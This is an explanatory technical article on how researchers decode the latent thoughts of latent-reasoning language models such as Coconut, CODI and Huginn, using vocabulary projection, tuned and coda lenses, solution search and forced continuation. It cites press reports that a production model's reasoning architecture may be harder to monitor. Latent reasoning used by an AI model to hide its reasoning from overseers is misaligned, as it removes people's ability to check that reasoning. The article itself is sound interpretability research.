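# Decoding latent thoughts in language models, and when token probabilities can be read as a value function

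## Hidden states, latent thoughts and the models studied

Latent reasoning is a family of methods in which a language model passes some of its intermediate results from step to step as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and writes out only the answer. Most reasoning models instead write their intermediate steps in words that anyone can read, a practice known as chain of thought. Because vectors aren't readable in this way, researchers have developed decoders, which take a vector from the middle of a computation and return words, candidate answers or whole reasoning steps. How useful a decoder's output is depends on where the vector came from and what information training rewarded the model for storing in it.

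The models studied are small. According to *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), most work of this kind has used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or models with one to two billion parameters. The GPT-2 that *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) uses is typical, with 124 million parameters, 12 layers, and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

### From a hidden state to a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

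To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state $h$ at the current position and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product $Wh$ is a list of scores, one per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{(Wh)_v}}{\sum_u e^{(Wh)_u}}$$

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, and the vocabulary had three tokens: "terpus", "fompus" and "Tom". The first two are nonsense nouns like those in the test puzzles. Let the tokens' rows in $W$ be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), respectively. For $h$ = (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

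In ordinary chain of thought, the model picks one token, say "terpus", and the embedding of that token becomes the input at the next position. This input would be the same whether "terpus" had narrowly beaten "fompus", which had a probability of 0.27, or had a probability of 0.99 itself. Attention does not recover the lost information either. Later positions can use hidden states from earlier ones, but each layer uses only the outputs of the layer below, so no layer uses the top layer's output. That output affects later computation only through the chosen token. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2 models with a vocabulary of 50,260 tokens, so each choice conveys at most about 16 bits.

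Writing steps down still helps a great deal, because each token the model writes carries an intermediate result back through all the layers. Latent reasoning is meant to keep these extra passes without making the model choose a token each time.

### Coconut: feeding the hidden state back

In December 2024 a group at Meta proposed the simplest way of doing this. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, call their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A run goes as follows:

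1. The model reads the question and then a special marker that opens latent mode. The last layer produces a hidden state $h_1$ at the marker.
2. No token is chosen. The vector $h_1$ itself goes into the next input position, where an embedding would normally stand.
3. The layers run again, with attention to the question, the marker and the new input, and produce $h_2$. That vector becomes the following input, and so on for a fixed number of steps.
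4. A closing marker switches the model back to ordinary generation, and softmax over $Wh$ picks the words of the answer.

The vectors $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are latent thoughts. A hidden state can replace an embedding as the next input because the two have the same width and the model's final normalization layer keeps the numbers from growing too large. In the two-number example, the next input would be (2, 1), which in principle preserves the relative standing of "terpus" and "fompus" for the next step. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token distribution undefined during latent mode because they do not intend these vectors to become words, but they point out that one can still compute softmax($Wh$) to inspect a latent thought.

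Other designs feed back something between words and raw vectors. Soft Thinking, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes it, feeds back a mixture of word embeddings weighted by their probabilities, such as 0.72 of "terpus", 0.27 of "fompus" and 0.01 of "Tom". These weights are readable by construction, but a Coconut thought need not be such a mixture. ByteDance's *Recycler* (2026) gives each step both the embedding of the written token and the previous hidden state, so the text stays readable but no longer contains everything passed from one step to the next.

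### The test problems

Three datasets supply most of the evidence, and each comes with written solution steps against which a researcher can compare decoded thoughts.

GSM8k-Aug consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. Its creators used GPT-4 to expand the training set of the older GSM8k to 385,620 problems, and they reduced the solutions to equations. In one problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The solution is 600×30/100 = 180, 600×10/100 = 60, 180+60 = 240, 600−240 = 360. The intermediate numbers are convenient targets for a decoder, but the listed solution is rarely the only valid one. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) added alternative solutions from a companion dataset and found a median of five valid solutions per problem. A decoder that finds numbers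 missing from the reference solution may therefore have found a different valid solution.

PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In one, Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, and the model must take six deductive steps to decide whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false. Hao and colleagues thought these puzzles had too few false paths to test planning, so they built ProsQA, with 17,886 training puzzles and 500 test puzzles. Each ProsQA puzzle describes a directed graph in sentences. The nodes are named individuals and invented categories, and an arrow means "is a". The average graph has 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest path to the answer averages 3.8 arrows. The question names an individual and two categories, and the model must say which category can be reached from the individual by following the arrows.

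Here is a very small puzzle of the same kind:

> Tom is a terpus. Tom is a fompus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every fompus is a yerpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Ann is a shumpus. Every shumpus is a scrompus. Is Tom a lempus or a scrompus?

The next step from Tom can be terpus or fompus. The path through fompus ends at yerpus, which doesn't answer the question. The path through terpus leads to brimpus and then lempus, so the written solution is "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus."

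The two sentences about Tom give no reason to choose terpus over fompus, so a solver that works forwards has to look further along both branches or guess. A solver could also trace the arrows back from lempus to Tom, which involves no choices in this graph. Or it could notice that scrompus belongs to Ann's side and answer "lempus" by elimination. The ProsQA generator always picks a wrong category that the named individual can't reach, taking it from the descendants of a second starting node, and it balances the sizes of the two families to make shortcuts harder. All three strategies produce the same answer, and guessing between two options is right half the time, so high accuracy on ProsQA is little evidence of how a model reached its answers.

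### What Coconut's training rewards

Off the shelf, GPT-2 has never received its own hidden states as input. Hao and colleagues accustom it to them in stages, a curriculum that they adapted from earlier work on training models to skip written steps. Stage 0 is ordinary training on the question, the written steps and the answer. At stage $k$ they remove the first $k$ written steps and put $k \times c$ latent thoughts in their place, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step: one for the logic puzzles, two for arithmetic. For the puzzle about Tom the stages look like this:

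| Stage | Latent thoughts | Text on which the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 1 | 1 | Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 2 | 2 | Every brimpus is a lempus. Tom is a lempus. |
| 3 | 3 | Tom is a lempus. |

The longest ProsQA solutions have six steps, so the curriculum runs to stage 6, and the finished model uses six latent thoughts on every puzzle. Because even a three-step puzzle gets six thoughts, thoughts and steps cannot simply be paired one to one. The arithmetic curriculum has three such stages, then a fourth that removes all remaining written steps and keeps the number of thoughts at six.

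The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of the correct text. At stage $k$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_m \log p\,(y_m \mid x,\, h_1, \dots, h_{kc},\, y_{<m})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer. The question and the latent thoughts contribute no terms of their own. Since no token choice interrupts the chain of vectors, the training signal flows back from the remaining words through every latent thought to the weights that produced it.

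No term in this loss compares a latent thought with the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues note that the objective encourages a thought to help predict later reasoning, not to compress the removed text. Descriptions of the method often miss this distinction. For example, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives much the same loss but describes it as learning to "compress the prefix" into a latent state.

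Training puts some indirect pressure in that direction, but the table shows that it fades. At stage 1 the first words after the latent thought are "Every terpus". A vector that favours terpus, the result of the missing first step, over fompus makes those words more probable, so training rewards it. By stage 3 only "Tom is a lempus" is left, and any computation that ends with lempus ahead of scrompus gets the same loss, whether it went through terpus, backwards from lempus or by elimination. Weights that formed at stage 1 may well persist, and the curriculum clearly matters, since GPT-2 models that skipped it did no better than models without any reasoning steps. But the last stage does not specifically reward keeping terpus in the first thought. So although training allows terpus to appear there and at one time encouraged it, a model may be working exactly as trained even if a decoder doesn't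 find it.

### CODI: a teacher and a student in one network

The second model that appears throughout this literature is *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from King's College London, which keeps Coconut's loop but changes what surrounds it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the next input in both models as $g(h)$, where $h$ is the hidden state. In Coconut, $g$ leaves $h$ unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained two-layer network followed by a normalization step. Decoding a CODI thought from $h$ therefore reads the vector before the transformation, but the model's next step receives the vector after it.

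The larger difference lies in training. CODI has no stages. The same weights learn two tasks side by side. As teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it reads the question, runs through six latent thoughts and learns to write the answer alone. A third loss connects the two. Both tasks end with the prompt "The answer is:", and at the colon, just before the answer, Shen and colleagues pull the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer:

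$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

$M$ is the number of layers, and "sg", for stop-gradient, means that this term adjusts the student's states and treats the teacher's as fixed. At the colon, the teacher's states can draw on the whole written solution, while the student's can draw only on its latent thoughts. Matching the states therefore trains the student to encode in its latent thoughts the information that the written steps provide. The total training loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's loss, the student's loss and this term.

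Much of CODI's accuracy depends on the alignment term. GPT-2 trained with CODI solved 43.7% of the GSM8k test problems, but 24.5% without the alignment term, not far above the 19.1% solved by a GPT-2 trained to answer with no reasoning. Shen and colleagues also drop the final written step from the teacher's examples, because the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its state at the colon would then reflect little more than the copying. With the final step left in, accuracy fell to 31.7%.

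All of this supervision applies at or after the colon, when the six thoughts are over. As in Coconut, no single thought has a target, and the loss does not specify which thought should carry which intermediate result. A later method, SIM-CoT, ties each latent thought to a particular written step by adding an auxiliary decoder during training, as Duraipandian and colleagues describe it. Reading the third step out of the third thought of a SIM-CoT model therefore recovers a match that the method was designed to produce, whereas the same finding in plain Coconut or CODI would show something the model learned without being directly trained to do it.

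Shen and colleagues also trained CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B, which is about four times that size. Little of the decoding work uses larger models.

### Recurrent depth

A different design loops inside the network without changing the sequence of tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Two layers embed the input. A block of four layers then repeatedly updates a state that starts as random noise, taking in the embedded input on every pass. Two more layers turn the final state into word probabilities. The middle block can run any number of times, and 32 passes give a depth of 2 + 4×32 + 2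 = 132 layers. The number of passes varied at random during training so that the model would work at many depths. Huginn produces a token after each run of the loop, so it can be trained on ordinary text, without worked solutions. Its latent steps do not correspond to written steps, not even to ones that were removed. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded the looped states on arithmetic and found little evidence of a structured chain of reasoning in them, but did not rule one out.

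Press reports suggest that recurrent depth is now used outside research. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relates a report by The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), citing TechCrunch's account of the same report, identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Results from Coconut on GPT-2 do not carry over to such a system without further work, because the loop is in a different place and the training and scale are different.

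### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a decoder applied to the first latent thought in the puzzle about Tom gives "terpus" a probability of 0.6 and "fompus" 0.4.

The decoder's output shows that the latent thought contains information this decoder can use to produce these names. A different decoder might extract other information from the same 768 numbers, such as the distance to lempus.

The vector for a latent thought may contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to intervene in the computation. Li and colleagues, for example, overwrite a latent thought with zeros and count how often the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe check whether a model needs its latent thoughts at all before examining what those thoughts contain.

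The 0.6 might be the probability that the model would write "terpus" next if it had to continue in words. It would then be part of a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Or it might be an estimate of how likely a path through terpus is to end at the right answer, which would make it the output of a value function. Hao and colleagues propose the value reading for Coconut. In this puzzle the correct values are 1 for terpus, because lempus can be reached from it, and 0 for fompus, because neither lempus nor scrompus can be reached from it. So 0.6 for terpus and 0.4 for fompus could be exactly right as next-word probabilities, but each would be off by 0.4 as a value.

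## Reading a latent thought as a list of likely words

The simplest decoder needs no training because it reuses the model's output matrix $W$. It multiplies a hidden state by $W$, applies softmax and lists the most likely words. This method is vocabulary projection, which many papers call the logit lens, after "logit", the usual name for a score before softmax. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 already gave sensible words.

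### The formula at any layer

Write $h^{\ell}$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $N$ for the model's final normalization, which rescales a vector just before the output matrix. Vocabulary projection at layer $\ell$ gives token $v$ the probability

$$p^{\ell}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,N(h^{\ell})\big)_v$$

At the last layer, $L$, this is the same calculation that produces the model's next word. Training shaped $W$ and the last-layer states together so that their product would predict text, which makes the method natural there. It has less justification at earlier layers. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives, $h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + F_{\ell}(h^{\ell})$, so the model's real scores depend on all the updates still to come:

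$$\text{scores} = W\,N\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h^{k})\Big)$$

Projecting $h^{\ell}$ directly amounts to setting that sum to zero.

In the earlier two-number example, the rows are (1, 0) for "terpus", (0, 1) for "fompus" and (−1, 0) for "Tom", and we ignore normalization. The hidden state a few layers before the end is (−1, 2), so the scores are −1, 2 and 1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.04 for terpus, 0.71 for fompus and 0.26 for Tom. The remaining layers then add (3, −1), so the final state is (2, 1) and terpus becomes the most likely word, with probability 0.72.

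The early lead for fompus has two possible explanations. The remaining layers may have done some computation specific to this puzzle that changed the outcome, in which case the projection correctly showed a provisional guess. Or those layers may add (3, −1) to the hidden state for every input. In that case fompus was never the model's provisional guess, and the projection left out a constant that the model always adds. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single list of words.

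### Why earlier layers are harder to read

A transformer's architecture doesn't force all its layers to represent words in the same way. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 even if each layer began by rotating the previous layer's vector. The rotated vectors would hold the same information, but multiplying them by $W$ would give nonsense. Ordinary training discourages this. Each layer adds to what it receives, so leaving a vector mostly unchanged is easy, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top words typically went from nonsense to rough guesses of the right kind, and then to good guesses by the middle of the network. After "an aut", the projection gave "oreceptor" in earlier layers and "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive", in later ones.

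Other models are less orderly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in the openly released models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the token the model had read. To check whether the projection favours some words everywhere, they averaged each word's projected probability over a large body of text and compared the averages at each layer with those at the last. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. So a word may rank high on a list from a middle layer for reasons unrelated to the text.

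Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction before the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}^{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = W\,N(A_{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The pair $(A_{\ell}, b_{\ell})$ is the "translator" for layer $\ell$. The vector $b_{\ell}$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. The matrix $A_{\ell}$ is needed because, as the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, explains, representations may also be rotated or stretched from layer to layer. In the toy example, $b$ = (3, −1) repairs the constant shift. If the earlier layer instead held every vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise from its final position, the matrix

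$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

would turn (−1, 2) into (2, 1). Either correction works for this one vector, so fitting a translator takes many hidden states.

To fit the translator, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ until the lens's distribution is as close as possible to the last layer's, again by KL divergence. The target is the model's own prediction, so learning facts about the text that the model has missed would not improve the fit. The resulting predictions were less biased than the plain projection's and closer to the final output. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden states that most affected the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately, which is some evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar features.

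However, this choice of target can hide intermediate steps, because a translator is trained to predict what the last layer will produce at the same position. If a middle layer holds 180 and later layers will turn it into 360, a good translator may well return 360. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a newer alternative with a different target. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use it to measure the average causal effect of an internal activation on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts.

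### From written words to latent thoughts

A Coconut thought is a last-layer hidden state, so it needs no translator. But the argument for trusting the last layer applies only where training rewarded the model for predicting a word, and Coconut's loss has no term at the latent positions. We therefore have to test whether projection gives anything meaningful there.

One reason to expect that it might is that GPT-2 uses a single table for both embeddings and output, so the row of $W$ for "30" is also the vector that the next position would have received if the model had written "30". A latent thought that scores high for "30" therefore partly resembles the input it replaced. The resemblance is less direct in CODI because a small trained network transforms the thought before the next step.

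A short list of words also leaves out more in some models than in others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on a typical arithmetic problem, the top ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability in Coconut, on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and in CODI on GPT-2. In CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, it took the top 5,000 tokens to reach 90%.

### Searching for a known solution

Early evidence that latent thoughts contain readable steps came from a few hand-picked examples. In a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop, Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the inspection and ran it on 1,194 GSM8k-Aug test problems, using Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2. They left out the logic puzzles because the models could almost always answer those without any latent thoughts in an earlier experiment.

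In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku, and the question is how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe turn it into a computation tree with the answer, 70, at the root. Below the root are the two numbers added in the last step, 30 and 40. Below 30 are 10 and 3, and below 40 are 5 and 8.

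They then project the last-layer state at every latent position and keep the ten highest-ranking tokens. Coconut gave the correct answer, 70, and the start of each list is shown below. Position 1 is the marker that opens latent mode, and position 7 is where the model reads its sixth and last thought. Some numbers appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a number with and without a space before it.

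| Position | Three highest-ranking tokens | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker, 3, 10 | 10 and 3 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 3 | end-of-text marker, full stop, "whereas" | none |
| 4 | answer marker, 5, 8 | 5 and 8 |
| 5 | 40, 40, 44 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | answer marker, 30, end-of-text marker | 30 again |
| 7 | 70, 70, 74 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

The search works backwards from the answer, starting with 70 at the answer position and looking for 30 and 40 in the lists at earlier positions. It finds 40 at position 5, and the numbers that produce it, 5 and 8, at position 4. It finds 30 at position 2, and 3 and 10 at position 1. Each number must appear earlier than the result that depends on it, and the search succeeds only if it finds every number in the tree.

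A more lenient version of the search can also take numbers directly from the question, so 10, 3, 5 and 8 need not appear in any latent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran both versions, first with the dataset's solution and then with any of the known alternatives. As a control, they searched each problem's lists for five random solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. The figures are percentages of problems where the search succeeded.

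| Solution | Question numbers count | Coconut, right answers | CODI, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own | no | 54 | 5 | 19 | 2 |
| Dataset's own | yes | 85 | 61 | 29 | 19 |
| Any known | no | 65 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Any known | yes | 93 | 71 | 36 | 24 |
| Best of five random | yes | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The lenient search finds a valid solution for 93% of correctly answered problems in Coconut and 71% in CODI. The difference between the strict and lenient searches is much larger for CODI, because CODI's thoughts mostly hold results and not the numbers that go into them. One problem is to find the cost of eating 2 yogurts a day for 30 days when 4 yogurts cost $5. CODI's lists contain 60 (the number of yogurts) and 15 (the number of four-packs), but the numbers given in the problem don't appear where the search needs them.

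In an expanded version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, where Coconut behaved more like CODI. For Coconut on Llama and CODI on both models, the lenient search succeeded in 65% to 71% of correctly answered problems, and the strict search in only 8% to 17%. Storing the operands as well as the results therefore seems to be specific to Coconut on GPT-2 rather than a general feature of latent reasoning.

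The lenient test is easy on short problems. A two-step solution has only one intermediate result, so once the question's numbers count, the search has one number left to find. Success falls as solutions get longer:

| Steps in solution | Coconut, % found | Correct answers checked | CODI, % found | Correct answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 69 | 13 |
| 2 | 99 | 187 | 85 | 222 |
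| 3 | 95 | 143 | 73 | 172 |
| 4 | 79 | 47 | 50 | 88 |
| 5 | 38 | 13 | 20 | 20 |

Nearly half of the correct answers come from problems with one or two steps. For solutions of three steps or more, these figures are about 88% for Coconut and 62% for CODI. The five-step rates are based on very few problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited ability to maintain long solutions, but the search also has more chances to miss something that is there when the tree is longer.

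The random solutions are a weaker control than they appear. The search first checks whether a solution's final answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. A solution from another problem usually ends in a different number, so most of the random ones presumably fail this check, whatever the latent thoughts contain. The control does show that ten tokens per position are too few to match an arbitrary solution. A stricter control would use invalid solutions that combine numbers from the question and arrive at the model's answer.

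That first check also affects the comparison between right and wrong answers. When the model is right, the correct answer is at the top of the list, so the check always succeeds. When the model is wrong, the correct answer is in the top ten only 46.5% of the time for Coconut and 49.9% for CODI. Among wrong answers that pass the check, the search finds a full solution roughly 77% of the time for Coconut and 48% for CODI. These rates are still below the 93% and 71% for right answers, but the gap is much smaller than the overall wrong-answer rates of 36% and 24% suggest.

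The lists can contain the numbers for a valid solution even when the model answers incorrectly, partly because the projections rarely include arithmetic operators. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut's lists contain 40 and 100, as they should, but it answers 140, apparently because it added instead of subtracting. The correct answer, 60, appears further down the same lists, so this problem counts as one where the search found a valid solution.

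### What the search misses

Latent thoughts can be readable even when the search fails. One problem starts with 120 watermelons, of which Ashlyn harvests 30%, then three quarters of the remainder. The correct results are 36, 84, 63 and 21, and each tops one of Coconut's lists in that order, so anyone reading the lists would recognise the solution. The search fails because the dataset represents 30% as 30/100 and no list contains 100.

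More generally, vocabulary projection ranks single tokens, but many numbers and names take several. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat the first non-zero whole-number token as the full number, so a 5 counts as finding 0.5. This workaround can produce false matches and miss real ones. It would help little with the invented names in ProsQA, which can share their first few letters, so comparing them requires the probability of the whole name.

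The list of valid solutions is also incomplete. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution computes 36 + 40 = 76 and then 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's lists contain 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, which fits a solution that adds all three numbers at once. The alternatives in the companion dataset always have as many steps as the original, so they don't include this shorter solution. In another problem, the solution computes 6 + 15 = 21 and then 21 × 4 = 84, but 21 is missing from Coconut's lists. The model may have skipped this step, but 210 and 2100 appear in Coconut's last list, so it may instead have stored 21 in a form that projection shows badly.

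Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their percentages are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. This is reasonable for the misses, but it ignores false positives, such as a number that is in the top ten by coincidence or one that the model stores but never uses. They acknowledge in the expanded paper that the evidence is correlational. Showing that CODI needs its stored results requires activation patching, which involves replacing those results and checking whether the answer changes.

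### Working forwards without a known solution

A more basic limit of the backward search is that someone has to know the solution in advance. The search can confirm that a model's thoughts match an expected method, but it can't discover an unexpected one, and a model that reaches a wrong answer may well have used a method no one listed. In the expanded paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore add a second procedure called forward chaining.

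At each latent position, forward chaining takes the highest-ranking whole number and assumes it is the result of a step. It then looks for combinations of available numbers and the four arithmetic operations that produce that result. The available numbers include earlier results, numbers from the question and high-ranking numbers from a preceding list. Several combinations often fit, so the procedure tests them by editing the question.

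The example uses CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The top number in the third latent list is 17, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 23 in the question turns the 17 into 18, which fits both calculations. Changing 5 to 6 gives 16, which fits only 22 − 5. Changing 10 to 20 leaves the 17 unchanged, although 5 + 22 − 20 would be 7. So 22 − 5 is the better explanation. The procedure continues in this way and assembles 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which is the expected solution.

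The procedure runs three such tests on each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when every step had to pass at least one test, 84% when every step had to pass at least two, and 67% when every step had to pass all three. Requiring only one pass is too lenient, since the false explanation 5 + 22 − 10 also passes one test. Requiring all three may be too strict, because a model can change its method or make an arithmetic mistake when the question changes.

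The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps in these cases, which would make it more likely to miscalculate. Changing the base model from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B cut Coconut's share of verified solutions by up to 49 points but changed CODI's by no more than 8.

Forward chaining provides better evidence than the backward search about where a number comes from, because it shows that the number changes with the question. It doesn't show that later steps depend on that number. It also works only on problems whose numbers are all different and each fit in a single token, which left 460 of the 1,194 test problems.

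### When the reading depends on the lens

The results so far come from the last layer. At earlier layers, researchers have to choose a lens, and the choice can change what they find.

Tests of the tuned lens on CODI are informal. One blogger applied it to a public CODI checkpoint of Llama 3.2 1B and gave the model a problem about a team of 3 that recruits 5 more people, after which every member recruits another 2. The correct answer is 24, since 8 members recruit 16 more. Plain projection showed the intermediate results, 8 and 16. A tuned lens that the blogger had trained on ordinary text positions also showed 10 in thoughts 1, 3 and 5. The write-up counts this as finding the final answer, but the lens did not reveal the correct answer early. Adding 2 to 8 gives 10, so the lens may have picked up a plausible error, or even the model's own wrong answer.

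The same tests show how much a tuned lens depends on its training data. Translators fitted to thoughts 1, 3 and 5 produced numbers even at the position before latent reasoning began. Translators fitted to thoughts 2, 4 and 6 produced many more text tokens and line breaks. Those fitted to all the thoughts largely reproduced the last layer's words at earlier layers, and they failed on ordinary text. The blogger suspected overfitting, but the training objective also rewards matching the last layer. The last layer's distribution is a questionable target at a latent position, because it was not trained to predict anything there.

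Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, presents a harder case because its training never made passes through the loop stand in for written steps. In July 2025, researchers at Brown and Harvard compared two lenses on it in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. One was plain vocabulary projection. The other, the coda lens, first sends the hidden state through Huginn's two closing layers, which together form its "coda":

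$$\text{scores} = W\,N\big(C(N(h))\big)$$

$C$ is the coda, and R1 to R4 are the four layers of the loop. Normally, the coda receives only R4's output from the last pass. The researchers set the loop to 16 passes and gave the model arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions and examples to make it give only the answer.

Over 100 questions, plain projection ranked the model's eventual answer high at most layers but low at R4, while the coda lens ranked it high at R4 and low elsewhere. For one R4 state, plain projection's top five tokens were "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave five numerals. At R1, plain projection gave mostly numerals, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only plain projection could have concluded that Huginn stops doing the arithmetic at the end of every pass and resumes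 it at the start of the next.

R4 differs from the other layers because its output goes to both the coda and the start of the next pass. The researchers suggest that this may force it into a different representation. The coda lens is also better justified at R4. The number of passes varied during training, so the coda had to produce words from R4 states at many depths, and the lens's output there is close to what Huginn would have answered if the loop had stopped at that point. At R1, the lens gives the coda a kind of input that it never received in training.

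The researchers looked for step-by-step reasoning using the more readable combinations, plain projection at R3 and the coda lens at R4. A model that solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should favour 6 first and 7 later. They used 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. On average, both numbers rose quickly in the rankings during the first few passes, and the final result stayed ahead of the intermediate one. But in most examples, the order reversed around the sixth pass. The researchers suggest that Huginn may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave closer study to future work.

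This is weak evidence that Huginn doesn't reason in steps. The researchers chose the two combinations partly for agreeing best with the model's final prediction, which may favour the final result over the intermediate one. Huginn may also have done little step-by-step computation for either lens to find, since it answered only 19% of these sums correctly. On GSM8K word problems, again without written reasoning, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it could write out its steps.

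## Making the model continue in words after some latent thoughts

In forced continuation, a researcher lets the model take some of its latent thoughts, ends latent mode early and examines what the model writes next. Taking the reading at this slightly later point avoids a problem with vocabulary projection, which lists words for a position where Coconut's training never rewarded the model for predicting one. Hao and colleagues used forced continuation on GPT-2 to support the claims that Coconut searches the graph in ProsQA puzzles and estimates a value for each node.

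### Closing latent mode early

The person running Coconut places the closing marker, normally after six thoughts on ProsQA. In forced continuation the marker goes after $k$ thoughts instead, where $k$ can be anything from 0 to 6, and the weights stay the same. With $k = 1$, the puzzle about Tom runs like this:

1. The model reads the question and the opening marker, and produces $h_1$.
2. The vector $h_1$ fills the next position and the layers run there. Their final output would normally become $h_2$, but here it goes unused.
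3. The closing marker takes the following position. In stage 1 of the curriculum, the text after it was "Every terpus is a brimpus", so the model should now write "Every".
4. The distribution over the next word then shows how the model divides its probability between "terpus" and "fompus".

Between step 2 and step 4, the information in $h_1$ can pass through 12 more layers, spread over three positions, and projection uses none of that computation.

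This makes forced continuation easier to justify as a measure of what the model would write, since stage $k$ of the curriculum trained the model to write step $k + 1$ after $k$ thoughts. It is weaker evidence about the thought itself, because later positions can also attend to the question. The model might identify terpus as the better choice only after the closing marker, even if $h_1$ contained nothing about it. Setting $k = 0$ provides a control, in which the written solution begins "Tom is a" and the next word is a choice between the same two candidates. If terpus gets the same probability with and without the thought, the thought has had no visible effect on that choice.

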